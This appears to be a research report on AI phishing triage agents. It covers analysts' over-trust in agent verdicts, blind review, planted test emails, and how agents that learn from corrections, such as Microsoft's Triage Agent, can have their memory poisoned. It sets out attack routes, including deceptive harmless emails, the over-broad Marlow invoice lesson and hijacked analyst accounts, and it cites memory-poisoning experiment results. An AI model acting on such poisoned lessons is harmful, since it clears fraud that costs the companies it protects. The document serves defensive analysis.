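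Studies outside phishing also disagree. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that the AI fails to flag, which is closer to the error that increased in Microsoft's trial.

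Automation bias can affect professionals doing their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence for it when experts performed realistic tasks from their own field than when online workers judged unfamiliar ones. But Microsoft's participants were professional analysts, and a study of radiologists found a much larger effect. In that study, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Experience helped but did not remove the problem: when the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

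### Explanations and blind review

Explanations meant to reduce over-trust can make it worse. In an experiment on answering factual questions, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Showing sources made them rely less on wrong answers. This suggests showing email analysts the domain's registration date or the sender's previous messages, not just the agent's argument that the email is harmless.

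Wang and colleagues suggest wording the two verdicts differently. The AI could state plainly that a message is phishing, but when it finds nothing wrong, it could say that the evidence is insufficient and suggest a safe way to check. They did not test this. Analysts might learn to ignore the warning if the agent added it to hundreds of harmless emails a week.

The agent can also collect evidence and leave the verdict to the analyst. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a security team's assistant that does this by gathering information from several systems and drafting a report. The researchers gave it to other analysts only once they themselves were comfortable relying on its output to close cases. That was a sensible precaution, but it also shows that people can come to depend on a system that never makes the final decision.

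Improving the display may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

In blind review, the analyst judges the email before seeing the agent's verdict, so the verdict can't influence that first judgment. If the two disagree, someone looks at the email again. According to *Trusting the Tool*, making people decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Microsoft's trial is consistent with this: analysts who didn't see the verdict caught 83% of the phishing emails that the agent had supposedly missed, while those who saw it caught 54%. Bono does not report how many of the planted errors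 the Blind group caught, which would be a useful further test.

The disadvantage of blind review is that it raises many false alarms. Without seeing the agent's verdict, analysts wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had judged correctly. In the example with 880 closed reports, blind review would catch about 20 of the 24 missed phishing emails but also raise about 300 false alarms. A second reviewer would have to check the cases where the analyst and the agent disagreed, and might over-trust the agent too.

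A company that lacks the resources for this could have reviewers check a random tenth of the closed reports without seeing the agent's verdict. At the trial's rates, this would find only about 8% of the missed phishing, but the company could use the results to estimate how much the agent misses. The reviewers should receive these reports mixed with others, or they will guess that the agent has already judged the reports harmless.

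### Planted test messages

To interpret the results of a blind review, the company also needs to know how much phishing its reviewers miss. The reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to this. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents, and their confidence stayed about the same across tasks even though their success at finding defects varied substantially.

The company can measure what share of phishing emails reviewers catch by planting known ones in the review queue. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a similar method at airports, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage to measure screeners' performance and give them regular feedback. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted emails and find 10 other phishing emails in a sample of 500 closed reports, the sample probably contained 12 or 13.

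Planted messages can also make reviewers better at finding real ones. Becker and colleagues asked students to search screens of similar shapes for a T or an O, each of which appeared in a tenth of the ordinary trials. When the researchers added trials that always contained a target, the students found 75.6% of the targets in the ordinary trials, up from 68.0%, without a significant increase in false alarms. The benefit seemed to come from making the targets feel less rare.

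Searching for letters is much simpler than judging an email, and the extra trials made up a quarter of the total, far more than most security teams would accept. The researchers also found no improvement for a target that never appeared in the extra trials. If a company planted only fake parcel notices, its analysts might get better at spotting those but no better at spotting fraudulent invoices.

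The planted emails should therefore include many kinds of phishing, especially kinds that the agent has missed before. Some should carry a false "not malicious" verdict, as in Microsoft's trial, because an analyst who can recognise phishing without help may still accept the agent's wrong verdict. The company also has to keep these false verdicts out of any feedback the agent learns from.

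## Triage agents that learn from analysts' corrections

Some triage agents store analysts' corrections, so one analyst's mistake can affect how the agent classifies later emails. Microsoft's agent saves each correction as a written lesson and consults it when a similar email arrives, without retraining its language model. No one seems to have published an account of an attack on a phishing triage agent through this kind of feedback, either in an experiment or at a real company. The concern is based on how the feedback works and on experiments with other agents.

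### How a correction becomes a lesson

Microsoft released the agent as the Phishing Triage Agent and renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent when it began to handle other types of alerts. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) called it the Triage Agent and said it could triage about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. According to its documentation, the agent learns from feedback only on email and collaboration alerts.

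Suppose the agent flags a reported email as phishing and an analyst disagrees. Microsoft describes the following steps:

1. The analyst changes the verdict and explains why in ordinary language.
2. The analyst either saves the explanation as a record only or chooses to teach the agent with it.
3. For teaching, the system turns the explanation into a lesson and shows a preview. It also checks that the feedback is relevant to the email and doesn't conflict with earlier feedback.
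4. If the analyst saves the lesson, it enters the agent's memory.
5. When a similar email arrives, the agent uses the lesson as supporting evidence for its verdict.

A lesson therefore does not necessarily decide the verdict, but Microsoft does not say how much weight it carries. Microsoft promised in its launch announcement, *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), that the agent would become more accurate "with every interaction", which can only be true if the corrections are right.

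### Why most corrections teach leniency

The agent closes the reports it considers harmless and leaves the flagged ones for analysts, so analysts see its false alarms but seldom its misses. A mail filter gets the opposite kind of feedback from its users.

In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, the agent flagged 120, including 24 false alarms, and closed another 24 that were phishing. Analysts who review only the flagged reports can change verdicts only from "malicious" to "not malicious". At the error rates in Microsoft's trial, they would rightly overrule about 11 of the 24 false alarms and wrongly overrule about 12 of the 96 real phishing emails. If the agent learned from every correction, about half of its feedback would be wrong.

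The real share is probably lower, since an analyst who bothers to write a lesson has probably checked the email carefully.

### How a bad lesson gets in

An attacker could try to cause such a mistake with an email that looks suspicious enough for an employee to report it and the agent to flag it, but routine enough for an analyst to overrule the agent. This is easier if the email is harmless. For example, they could send a clumsy delivery notice with a harmless link from a domain that will later send phishing. The analyst finds nothing malicious and teaches the agent that notices from this domain are legitimate. As with the attack on SpamBayes, a careful reviewer would give the email the same label.

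A correct judgement can also produce a bad lesson if the analyst generalises beyond what they checked. Microsoft warns analysts against generalisations such as "Mass internal emails with attachments are phishing", which would make the agent flag too many emails. All six of its examples of well-written feedback give reasons to suspect an email, such as a rule that emails from benefits providers must come from a particular domain. An agent that applies this rule properly can still suspect an email from the right domain. A lesson that a type of email is legitimate is more dangerous because it can lead the agent to clear phishing emails, and Microsoft gives no example of how to write such a lesson safely.

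Finally, a dishonest analyst, or an attacker who has taken over an analyst's account, can write a false lesson directly. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls attacks on agents impractical if they require direct access to the memory or the user's credentials. That objection is weaker here, since many phishing emails are sent to steal passwords. Someone with an analyst's account could also close alerts by hand, but a false lesson would keep working after the company reset the password.

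### A lesson about a supplier's invoices

In this invented example, a supplier called Marlow Print starts sending its invoices through a billing service, LedgerPost. An employee reports one, and the agent flags it because the sender is new and the bank account has changed. An analyst phones Marlow on a number already on file and learns that both changes are genuine. The analyst corrects the verdict and explains that Marlow now uses LedgerPost and has changed banks.

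The system turns this into a lesson that Marlow invoices sent through LedgerPost are legitimate, even with new bank details. The preview looks right to the analyst, and the lesson contradicts no earlier feedback.

Four months later, a fraudster opens a LedgerPost account in Marlow's name and sends an invoice listing a different bank account. An employee reports the invoice. The agent would normally treat the new bank details as suspicious, but the lesson describes them as normal for Marlow. The agent closes the report as a false alarm, and the company pays the invoice.

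Marlow had confirmed only one bank account when the analyst phoned. A narrower lesson would cover only invoices that come from the LedgerPost account the analyst checked and request payment to that bank account.

| Reported email | Broad lesson | Narrow lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow's next ordinary invoice | Supports closing it | Supports closing it |
| Invoice from the fraudster's LedgerPost account | Supports closing it | Does not apply |
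| Invoice with new bank details from Marlow's own account, which a fraudster has hijacked | Supports closing it | Does not apply |
| Genuine invoice after Marlow changes banks again | Supports closing it | Does not apply, so an analyst may have to phone again |

The narrow lesson costs an occasional phone call, which the company should be making anyway when a supplier changes its bank details.

### When acceptance counts as confirmation

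In some systems, an analyst can teach an agent a mistake just by accepting its verdict. Suppose the agent labels a phishing email harmless and the analyst accepts this. If the system stores that acceptance as confirmation, the agent has a precedent for the next similar email. It may then repeat the wrong verdict more confidently, which makes the next analyst more likely to accept it.

Microsoft's agent avoids the simplest form of this loop because analysts have to choose to teach it. Other systems, such as the agent described in *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), learn from analysts' routine decisions to dismiss or escalate alerts. Counting automatic closures as confirmation would be worse still, since nobody may have looked at them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that a language model was good at filtering out false alarms but often closed alerts about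 real attacks.

*MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai et al., 2026) describes an agent that checks about 60,000 suspicious web addresses a week and reuses its own past verdicts. If it finds enough similar cases in its memory, it returns their majority verdict without a new investigation. In a test on addresses from social media, the agent's recall was 91% with the memory and 64% without it. The researchers assume that attackers cannot modify the memory. But an attacker who gets several phishing pages past the agent may put wrong verdicts into the memory without having access to it.

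Over-trust also weakens the protection that a majority vote normally gives. Suppose an agent called a phishing email harmless and then used the majority verdict of nine analysts who had each received a copy. At the trial's miss rates, the majority would be wrong about 1% of the time if the analysts had not seen the agent's verdict (a 17% miss rate each) and about 40% of the time if they had (46% each). This assumes that the analysts' errors are independent of each other. If they had all read the same misleading explanation, the 40% figure could be higher.

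*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop in an agent that writes and revises its own procedures. The agent treats every step that runs without an error as validated, including any step an attacker inserted. Closing a phishing report doesn't produce an error either, so a triage agent that used the same rule would treat a wrong closure as validated.

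### Experiments on poisoning an agent's memory

The closest experiments involve general-purpose agents that decide what to remember. The attacker puts false information in an email, document or web page, hoping that the agent will store it and act on it later. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent that stores this preference might leak every later invoice, whereas an agent without a memory might leak just one.

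In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) got assistants to store invented facts about their users up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. Storage alone does no harm, so Dash and colleagues measured both storage and whether the false information influenced a later session. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running the same language model. The table combines their rates for storage and later influence.

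| False information | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and later followed | Hermes: stored | Hermes: stored and later followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to remember something | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| A false fact presented as ordinary knowledge | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
| A false record of a past success | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |

Hermes stores information more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search. The false record of a past success is most like a bad triage lesson, and it is also hard to detect. The best unmodified detector caught 84% of attacks with telltale wording but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information.

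Yang and colleagues tracked one piece of false text through long sequences of tasks, using five memory systems. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the text influenced at least one later task in 15% to 46% of the sequences, depending on the memory system. When the researchers tuned the text for each system, it did so in 30% to 71%. Agents sometimes stored the false information again after using it, and the researchers suggest that several copies can make it look like an established precedent.

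The effect was weaker when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. The text then influenced no later tasks in one memory system and at most about 5% of them in the others. But in the worst-affected system, it still influenced at least one later task in 45% of the sequences.

These rates do not apply directly to Microsoft's agent, which stores a lesson only after an analyst saves it, removing the easiest method of attack for an outsider. But if an analyst does save a bad lesson, the agent has more reason to rely on it than on text from a stranger's email, and the system is designed to retrieve it whenever a similar email arrives.

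### What Microsoft's controls can stop

| Control | Deceived analyst | Over-broad lesson | Hijacked account or dishonest analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing to teach | Little help, since the analyst believes the correction | Helps if the analyst decides that one unusual email needs no lesson | No help |
| Preview and automatic checks | Little help, since the lesson matches the analyst's belief | The best chance to notice that the lesson covers too much | Little help, since the attacker can reword the lesson |
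| Permissions | No help | No help | Keep out most accounts, but not an analyst's |
| Audit log | Helps to trace the lesson after a fraud | Helps to trace the lesson after a fraud | Shows which lessons to examine after a break-in |

The conflict check compares a lesson only with earlier feedback, so it cannot catch the first false lesson on a subject. It may even make that lesson harder to correct, because an analyst who tried to teach the agent that the second Marlow invoice was phishing might get a conflict warning. The warning would lead the analyst to the old lesson, but only a Security Administrator can reject that lesson.

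An analyst can therefore add a lesson that they may be unable to remove. Administrators have to manage feedback one item at a time, so if an attacker saved 50 lessons from a hijacked account, an administrator would have to reject each one individually. Removing the agent deletes all its feedback at once, including the good lessons.

Rejecting a lesson changes only future verdicts, so the company would also have to find the reports the agent closed while the lesson was in use and review them again.

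### Testing and limiting new lessons

Microsoft's documentation does not mention expiry dates, a second approver or a test on past phishing before a lesson takes effect. Chen, Long and Wang's system runs such a test. It writes the agent's instructions from 100 past alerts and accepts a new version only if the agent still catches every threat among them. If no version passes, people handle the alerts.

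The researchers compared this system with two other learning methods on 150 later phishing alerts, of which 66 were real threats. Without any learned instructions, the agent missed one or two threats and closed only about 9 of the 84 harmless alerts. The two other methods closed more than 50 harmless alerts but missed about 10 threats each. The system with the replay test missed no threats and closed fewer than 30 harmless alerts. Nobody had poisoned the feedback in these tests, so learning from analysts can make an agent miss more threats even without poisoning.

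Like RONI, the SpamBayes defence that tested each message before learning from it, a replay test can only detect harm that shows up on past emails. If nobody had impersonated Marlow before, the broad lesson would pass. In another of the researchers' tests, on suspicious programs, instructions that had caught every past threat caught only 81% of later ones. A company could add altered copies of the email behind each lesson to the replay set, for instance with a different bank account or sender, and reject the lesson if the agent judged them harmless. It should also have experts check the labels in the replay set. Chen, Long and Wang used the analysts' own decisions as labels, so a phishing email that an analyst had wrongly dismissed would count as harmless.

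Second approval works best as a blind review that also hides the first analyst's explanation. At the trial's rates, and if the two analysts' errors were independent, only about 2 of the 12 mistaken lessons in the earlier example would survive, along with about 6 of the 11 correct ones. The company would lose some useful lessons, but most of those it kept would be right. A second approver would also stop an attacker who had hijacked only one account.

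Another Microsoft agent triages alerts about risky behaviour by employees. *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent* states that feedback on an alert affects only later alerts for the same user and policy. But *Data security alert triage agent generally available* states that the agent did not use feedback for its memory when it was generally released, so this limit may apply to a later version. A phishing agent could similarly limit each lesson to one sender and one type of request, and reject any lesson to treat new bank details or a request for a password as safe.

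Expiry dates are most useful against lessons that were taught in good faith but have gone out of date. If the Marlow lesson had expired after 90 days, the agent could not have used it to excuse the fraud four months later. An attacker who planted a lesson would use it before it expired. Renewal should require a fresh check with the supplier, because an analyst may otherwise renew a lesson just because it has caused no complaints.
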